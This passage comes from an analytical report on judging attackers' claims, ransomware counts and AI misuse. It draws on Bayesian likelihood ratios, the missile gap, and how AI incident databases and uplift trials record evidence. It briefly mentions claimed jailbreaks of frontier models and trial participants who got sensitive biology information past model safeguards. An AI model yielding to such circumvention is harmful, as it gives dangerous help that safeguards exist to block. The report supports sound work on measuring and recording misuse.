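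The likelihood ratios of separate pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent. Suppose a forum post claiming a breach has a likelihood ratio of 10. With a 1% prior, it raises the probability of a breach to about 9%. If a news site then repeats the post, the article adds nothing, because the reporter would have written it whether or not the post was true. An analyst who treated the article as a second, independent report would get a combined ratio of 100 and wrongly raise the probability to about 50%. An article would add evidence if it reported that the company had confirmed the breach.

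The rule also applies when analysts look for something and don't find it. In 1960 they might have considered two possibilities, a force of 160 launchers at 20 sites or a force of four launchers at one site. If they had a 10% chance of finding and recognising each site, they would have missed all 20 with a probability of 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, and the single site with a probability of 90%. Finding nothing would have been about 7.4 times as likely if the force was small, enough to raise an analyst's confidence in the small force from 50% to 88%.

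These numbers are invented, and the sites might not have been independent, because the Soviets could have hidden them all in the same unphotographed region. Even so, the estimators were too quick to dismiss the lack of evidence. Roland Inlow, a missile analyst at the CIA, thought a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and it was hard to explain why nobody had seen signs of them.

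Nobody knows a ransomware group's exact likelihood ratio, so the best guide is usually its record. If 80% of its earlier claims were genuine, 80% is a reasonable starting point for its next ordinary claim. That figure already reflects how rare breaches are, so combining it with the 1% prior would apply the same discount twice. An unusual claim, such as a small gang's claim to have robbed a central bank, should get a lower figure.

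### Estimating a total

Analysts often want to know how many attacks took place rather than whether one claim is true. Suppose ransomware groups make 800 claims in a month and 80% of them are genuine. A sceptical analyst would reduce the count to 640. But some victims never appear on a leak site, for instance because they paid quickly. If the groups claim only 40% of their real attacks, the 640 genuine claims are 40% of the true total, which is therefore 640 / 0.4 = 1,600. In general,

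real attacks = claims × genuine share / share of real attacks ever claimed.

The discount made the estimate worse, lowering it from 800 to 640 when the true number was 1,600. False claims and unclaimed attacks cancel out when the share of claims that are genuine equals the share of real attacks that are claimed. If the first share is larger, as it is here, the count is too low even before the discount.

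The result is sensitive to both shares, which are usually uncertain.

| Genuine share of claims | If groups claim 30% of real attacks | If they claim 40% | If they claim 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,600 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 80% | 2,133 | 1,600 | 1,067 |
| 90% | 2,400 | 1,800 | 1,200 |

These ranges give an estimate of between 800 and 2,400. Reporting a range instead of a single number shows where better data would help most. Here, the share of attacks that groups claim matters more than the share of claims that are genuine, although sceptics tend to focus on the second.

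To measure the share of attacks that groups claim, researchers need a list of real attacks that doesn't come from the attackers. They can then check how many of the victims appeared on leak sites. In a small example, CloudSEK discovered the files of a hacker who had compromised more than 20 organisations, only four of which appeared on Aurora's site. That would be under 20%, though not every intrusion ends in extortion. Police records would give a larger sample, but victims who go to the police may be less willing to pay, and therefore more likely to end up on a leak site. The share would then look too high, and the estimated total number of attacks would be too low.

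The correction works best when applied to one group at a time. Almost none of the claims by groups like 0APT are genuine, while other groups invent little but leave out many victims who paid. Applying an average correction to every group may give a roughly accurate world total but a badly wrong picture of which groups are dangerous.

### Who claims a terrorist attack?

Terrorism researchers have studied both kinds of error. Kearns, Conlon and Young (2014), in *Lying About Terrorism*, point out that more than half of terrorist attacks have no credible claim of responsibility. They describe four kinds of deception, in which a group claims an attack it didn't carry out, stages an attack so that a rival gets the blame, blames someone else after an attack that went badly, or says nothing.

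After the mass shooting in Las Vegas in October 2017, Islamic State called the gunman one of its soldiers, but the FBI found no connection. This false claim could mislead people about who was responsible, but it couldn't add a shooting to the statistics, because everyone knew the shooting had happened. But an invented ransomware victim adds an attack to the count. People who compile a database of bombings therefore mainly need to check who was responsible, while those who compile a database of computer break-ins also need to check that each attack happened.

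Whether a group claims an attack at all also follows a pattern. Abrahms and Conrad (2017), in *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming*, found that militant groups were less likely to claim attacks on civilians than attacks on military targets. They argue that killing civilians tends to hurt a group politically, so its leaders prefer to deny involvement. Hoffman (2010), in *Voice and Silence*, found that groups carrying out attacks in Israel were more likely to take credit when they had more rivals to distinguish themselves from.

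If criminals behave similarly, the share of attacks they claim will vary with the target. A ransomware group may readily list a manufacturer but be reluctant to list a children's hospital, because that could bring bad publicity and more police attention. Assuming the same share for both would then underestimate attacks on hospitals. A new group in a crowded market may also claim more than an established one, so a rise in claims could reflect competition rather than more attacks.

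### Which mistake costs more?

An improbable claim can still deserve a response. Suppose that searching a company's network costs €20,000 and that finding a real intruder early would save €2 million. The search is worth its cost if the probability of a breach is above 20,000 / 2,000,000, or 1%. Even the boastful group's claim, with its 2% chance of being true, justifies it. Shutting down the company's systems for a week might cost €500,000 and save the same €2 million. A shutdown would be worth its cost only if the probability were above 25%, so the company should search the network but keep its systems running.

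Bluffers can exploit this reasoning. If each of the 190 organisations on 0APT's first list had paid €20,000 for a search, they would have spent €3.8 million in response to a list that one person could have posted from a phone. Their best defence is to share their results quickly. Once the first dozen searches have found nothing, the probability that the next organisation was breached may fall below 1%, and it can skip the search.

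The missile gap shows how believing too much can harm a country. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the gap influenced the very close presidential election of 1960 and helped set patterns in the nuclear arms race that lasted beyond the Cold War. Better evidence was worth pursuing, but gathering it was dangerous. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph suspected ICBM sites, and captured its pilot.

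Concluding from the satellite photographs that Soviet ICBMs were only propaganda would also have been a mistake, because a boast that is false when made can come true a few years later. The four launchers of mid-1961 became 38 a year later and 91 the year after that. An estimate published by the State Department put the number in mid-1964 at 205 to 235. Penkovsky had called the existing force a hoax, but he also warned that it would grow because so much of the Soviet economy was working on missiles.

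Analysts can also overcorrect for a past mistake. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had been far more advanced than Western intelligence had thought. That made analysts readier to assume the worst in 2002, when that assumption was no longer correct.

Analysts can guard against this by keeping the probability separate from the stakes. If they raise an estimate because missing a real threat would be terrible, and the government then prepares for the worst for the same reason, the danger is counted twice. In the first example, the company should keep the probability at 2% and search anyway, but it shouldn't tell customers that a breach is likely.

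The effort needed to check a claim matters as much as the claimant's reputation. An AI developer can test a reported jailbreak in a few minutes, so it should do so even if the source has a history of exaggeration. A claim that the resulting answers would let a beginner make a weapon takes specialists much longer to assess and may be unsafe to test in full. For that kind of claim, the developer has to rely more on the likelihood ratio and should ask whether the person would have said the same about a useless answer.

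## How incident databases and misuse evaluations should record attackers' claims

People often use incident databases, which are shared records of harmful events, to estimate how frequently criminals misuse AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for such records, including spotting new risks, testing safeguards and estimating risks for insurance. The damage a false claim does depends on the use. Someone looking for new risks may waste an afternoon checking it, while an insurer who counts it as an attack will overestimate the risk.

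### Three AI databases and their rules

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news stories automatically. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs AI Incident Sharing, which lets organisations exchange reports privately.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MITRE's sharing scheme |
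|---|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | A specific event in which AI played a part in alleged harm or near harm | An event in which AI led to harm, or plausibly could | An incident involving an AI system in use |
| Is a news report enough? | Yes, if it supports the essential facts | Yes, news is the only source | Organisations can report directly |
| Rule for "alleged" | Detailed wording rules | None in its published method | None in its launch post |
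| Refuted claims | Editors revise, reclassify or remove the entry | No correction step in its published method | No correction step in its launch post |

Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records public allegations and doesn't rule on every fact. One source can be enough if it clearly supports the date, the AI system, what the system did and the harm. Editors prefer court filings, official investigations and independent reporting, but they may use a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. A hacker's Telegram post could qualify, though Atherton and McGregor tell editors to consider whether a source is independent or comes from someone involved.

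These rules would exclude many of the overclaims in earlier sections. An advert for a criminal chatbot describes no specific event, so it is at most an "issue", the database's category for hazards that haven't yet caused a known incident. The MIT paper's claim about 80.83% of ransomware would be excluded because nobody could break it down into identifiable AI attacks. A jailbreak demonstrated in a test wouldn't normally count as an incident either. A failed attack can count as near harm if it had a real target and something independent of the AI system prevented credible harm.

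Editors write "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" when a claim is unproven, and drop the hedge when, for example, a court establishes it. But readers can't tell from "allegedly" who made the claim. "Hackers allegedly used an AI agent to rob a bank" could come from the bank, a prosecutor or the hackers, who would have different reasons for saying it. Editors can name the source of an AI claim in a note, but notes are optional free text, which makes it hard to count the entries that rest on an attacker's word.

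Editors also have to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI, so they must roughly judge uplift before they can add an attack to the database. Some of the Aurora operator's break-ins with Cursor, for instance, might have succeeded without it, and nobody outside the group can easily tell which.

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise, reclassify or remove an entry if later reporting undermines the evidence that AI was involved. Removal corrects the count but also deletes part of the claimant's record. An analyst who found no entries for 0APT would treat it as an unknown group and miss its long list of false claims, which is the most useful thing to know about it. Keeping the entry, marking it as refuted and excluding it from totals would correct the count and preserve the record.

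### Automated news collection

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process with much less human judgement. A news service groups articles about the same event. Two OpenAI models then sort the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated stories. The models also label each article, and the monitor classifies the event by the most common label.

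That vote is a good safeguard only when the articles are independent. An anonymous post about Spain's finance ministry produced around 100 news stories, and a similar post about AI could easily win such a vote because every reporter would have read the same boast. The OECD warns that it doesn't independently verify the articles.

A late correction may not reach the original entry. A model writes the summary from three articles when the entry is added. The monitor attaches new articles to the entry for four days, and the OECD says later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. The leaked files that exposed 0APT's claims came out more than two months after its first posts. In a similar case, someone using the monitor could see the boast without the correction, or find the correction listed as a separate event.

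Other tools reuse these databases. An MIT tracker uses a language model to score the severity of incidents from the AI Incident Database's reports, and offers a preset search for severe harm by malicious actors. If a report repeats an attacker's exaggerated damage figure, the model could give the incident a high severity score because of it.

### Private reports and evidence levels

MITRE's scheme draws more directly on victims' reports. Organisations submit incidents from their own systems and gain access to other members' anonymised data (IT Brew, 2024). Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, say the aim is to share technical details about the attacker, the affected system and how the incident was detected.

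A victim has seen its own logs, so its report is usually better evidence than a leak-site post. But an anonymous report leaves out some of the information needed to judge it. If a company and its security supplier each reported the same attack anonymously, a reader might mistake the two reports for independent confirmation. MITRE could avoid this by giving both reports the same incident number while still hiding the names.

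MITRE also runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with a useful scale of evidence. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE updates the catalogue monthly and that users can now filter it by these levels.

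The scale separates laboratory results from real attacks, but it grades techniques rather than individual reports of their use. One false boast accepted as a real incident could move a technique to the top level. That level also doesn't show how often the technique works or whether it caused any harm.

### Older ways of recording claims

Terrorism researchers solved part of this problem long ago. The Global Terrorism Database, run by the START centre at the University of Maryland, records more than 200,000 attacks. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) requires at least one high-quality independent source for each attack. Once such a source has confirmed the attack, researchers may use the perpetrators' statements to document who claimed it and why.

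The database has separate fields for whether anyone claimed the attack, how they claimed it (by letter, phone call or video, for example) and whether groups made competing claims. Another field marks an attribution as suspected if it is based on speculation or a dubious claim. START also avoids using death tolls that come from a perpetrator. The database can therefore record a group's boast without adding an attack or inflating the number of deaths.

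The motive field is less helpful here because it records why the attacker carried out the attack. A database of AI misuse also needs to record why the attacker made the claim, which may be a different reason. A hacker might break into a company to steal money and then exaggerate the role of AI to sell a hacking tool.

START once had a field for whether a claim of responsibility was confirmed, but dropped it because the definition was unclear and researchers had filled it in inconsistently. LockBit's claim to have stolen data from the US Federal Reserve shows how that could happen. The group did have stolen data, but from a different bank, so neither "yes" nor "no" would have been accurate. A confirmation field has to specify which part of the claim somebody confirmed.

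START records attacks after a delay, so that early mistakes have time to surface, and can revise entries later. Because it requires a high-quality source, it can't record attacks that no such source has reported. Its counts are therefore probably too low in places with few good sources.

Computer security has formats for keeping doubtful reports without counting them as attacks. VERIS, a vocabulary for describing security incidents, lets users mark an incident as confirmed, suspected, a near miss or a false positive. According to the Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview*, the government's security unit marks an incident "confirmed" when something compromised or damaged the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and "suspected" while the unit can't tell whether this happened. Either label can later be changed to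 "false positive", so a refuted report can stay on file.

STIX, the format behind MITRE's sharing scheme, has a more precise scale. The 2019 draft of OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* lets whoever creates a record rate their confidence in its correctness from 0 to 100. The rating is optional, and a missing one means the confidence is unspecified. An earlier proposal on an OASIS mailing list included a plan to translate the scale into the Admiralty code's grades for information, with no mention of the code's separate grade for the source. A single number may therefore not show whether analysts doubt the claim or the person making it.

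The creator of a STIX record can revoke it permanently. Other organisations can't, but they can attach an "opinion" saying how strongly they agree or disagree with it, according to ServiceNow's *Threat opinions*. Revoking a record doesn't revoke edited copies, because an organisation that edits and republishes someone else's record has to give it a new identifier. The format recommends linking the new version to the original, and analysts who receive the copy need that link to find out that the original has been withdrawn.

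### Two entries rewritten

In a list of new threats, Colter and colleagues wrote that an X user called Pliny the Prompter had released "jailbreaking methods that can be used on frontier models". They didn't say which models the methods worked on, how often they succeeded or whether anyone had checked. The table below shows this item beside an entry from the ransomware tracker Breach House, which lists FutureTech AI as one of 0APT's victims.

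| Field | Jailbreaks in MITRE's post | Theft from FutureTech AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Pliny the Prompter | 0APT |
| Likely motive for the claim | Unknown | Ransom or new affiliates |
| Claimed | Working jailbreaks for the latest text and image models | Theft of model weights and users' prompts |
| Date | MITRE's post: 30 September 2024 | Claim: early 2026 |
| Confirmed access | None recorded | None |
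| Confirmed harm | None recorded | None |
| Who checked, and when | Not recorded | Halcyon, using server logs, April 2026 |
| Status | Claimed | Very probably false |

The jailbreaks may still have worked even where the entry says "none recorded". The user had posted demonstrations, and MITRE's partners may have tested them without saying so. For a jailbreak, "access" means that the model gave help it should have refused, and recording "harm" requires evidence that somebody used that help to hurt someone. The "none recorded" entries show readers what still needs checking, whereas the original sentence presents the methods as working.

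The difference between access and harm matters in confirmed attacks too. The hacker in Mexico got into a water utility's office network, but the attempt to reach its control systems failed. A single "confirmed" label could make it look as if the attack disrupted the water supply. The role of AI also needs its own field, because investigators may be sure that a break-in happened but not that an AI agent carried it out, as Bitdefender was after the attack on British schools.

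### Measuring uplift instead of asking about it

Even a truthful attacker may not know how much AI helped. A controlled uplift trial measures how much AI helps by randomly dividing people into two groups and giving both the same task and amount of time. One group can use AI and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Graders then score the results without knowing who had AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a difference in success beyond what chance would produce is probably due to AI.

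Before revealing the scores, researchers running misuse evaluations should ask participants how confident they are that they succeeded. Suppose two groups of 100 people attempt the same task, and 30 succeed with AI while 20 succeed without it. The measured uplift is ten percentage points. If 80 people in the AI group believe they succeeded, a survey would show an 80% success rate for that group, and at least 50 of them would be wrong about their own work. Outside the study, those people might boast in good faith about attacks that would never have worked.

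The result of a trial this size can still be misleading by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ten-point difference runs from about −2 to +22 points, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice the measured one. A statistically insignificant result therefore doesn't rule out uplift.

The best-known example of a gap between confidence and results is a 2025 experiment by the research group METR. Programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, but even afterwards they thought it had shortened their work by 20%.

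That result is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026, METR estimated that programmers returning from the first study worked about 18% faster with newer tools, with an uncertainty range from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR considered the data unreliable because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the estimated speedup too low. Analysts therefore can't correct self-reports by subtracting a standard amount, because the size and even the direction of the error can change as models improve.

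Two biology trials published in 2026 had very different results, mostly because they tested different things. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had 153 beginners attempt laboratory work resembling steps in making a virus. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet. Only nine people completed them across both groups, so the trial could have missed a large effect. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells.

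In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based problems as those without. Nearly 90% also said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards. The trial measured accuracy directly, but the account of the safeguards is a self-report that researchers could check against the chat logs. Both trials used models that are now well behind the best, so neither gives a current estimate.

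An evaluation should record the model's version, whether its safeguards were on, what the comparison group could use, what participants believed and what they achieved. It should also record how close the task was to a real attack, because a person who can answer questions about laboratory work may still be unable to do it.

### Weighing trials against reports of real misuse

Developers can't wait for confirmed misuse when the possible harm is a biological weapon. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its safeguards for models with high biological capability to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe harm. Under its safety framework, OpenAI applies these safeguards based on what a model can do. Because the model was new, an absence of known attacks would have been weak evidence that it was safe.

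For more common kinds of misuse, there is enough real-world evidence to compare with test results. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, makes this comparison for manipulation. Experiments suggest that AI-written material can persuade people about as well as human writing, but documented use in real manipulation campaigns was not yet widespread. The two findings are compatible because persuading a volunteer who has agreed to read a text is easier than getting strangers to notice it, which Doppelganger's operators struggled to do.

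Attackers' logs and claims can also suggest better tests. Researchers could build a practice network with the reused passwords and unpatched flaws that real attackers exploited, have teams with and without an AI agent attack it, and measure how far each team gets in a day. A boast could prompt such a test even if it turned out to be false, but it shouldn't be used as the estimate of uplift.

### The case against strict verification

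A database that excluded every unconfirmed claim would miss a lot of real misuse, because many victims and attackers keep quiet. If Aurora's operator had protected the server, outsiders might never have learned about most of the break-ins.

Strict rules could also discard useful warnings. Analysts doubted the ransomware group FunkSec before confirmed victims emerged, and TwoNet's boast was the best clue to who had broken into Forescout's decoy plant. Claims can also indicate a group's strength. More capable terrorist organisations are generally more willing to claim attacks, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

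The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary US reporting hub that would accept both confirmed harms and situations likely to cause harm. One of its models is aviation's confidential reporting system, which lets pilots report near misses. An AI company might similarly report a dangerous capability before anyone misuses it.

A tiered record would keep these warnings out of the count of confirmed attacks. An entry could start as "claimed", become "supported" when independent evidence appears, and end as "confirmed" or "refuted". Editors would grade access, the role of AI and harm separately. FunkSec's first claims would have started as "claimed" and moved up as victims confirmed them, while 0APT's would have started there and moved to "refuted". LockBit's Federal Reserve claim would have needed two outcomes, with the theft confirmed and the named victim refuted. Editors could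 list the intruders whom Forescout caught in March 2025 as "confirmed" from the start, even though they had claimed nothing.

Staff would have to recheck old entries, but the work could be manageable. The OECD's method page gives its monitor's output as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. If each recheck took 15 minutes, 30 entries would take one person seven and a half hours, or about a working day. Hard cases would take much longer, and some would never be resolved. Because the passage of time doesn't confirm a claim, unresolved entries should stay in the claimed tier with the date of the last check.

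Late confirmations can also distort trends. Suppose victims confirm 50 of one year's attacks by the end of that year, and another 60 during the next. If they also confirm 60 of the second year's attacks by the end of the second year, comparing that 60 with the first year's updated total of 110 shows a fall of 45%. Counting only attacks confirmed in the year they happened shows a rise of 20%, from 50 to 60. A database can prevent this mistake by regularly saving dated copies of its totals.

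Later summaries may drop the tier labels, as they often do with leak-site counts. A database can make that less likely by showing the confirmed count by default, putting the claimant's name in each entry's title and including the entry's status in every download. A journalist could still add the tiers together, and a group like 0APT could still fill the lowest tier with 190 invented claims in a week. The database should therefore also show how many claims each claimant has made and how many of their earlier ones proved true.
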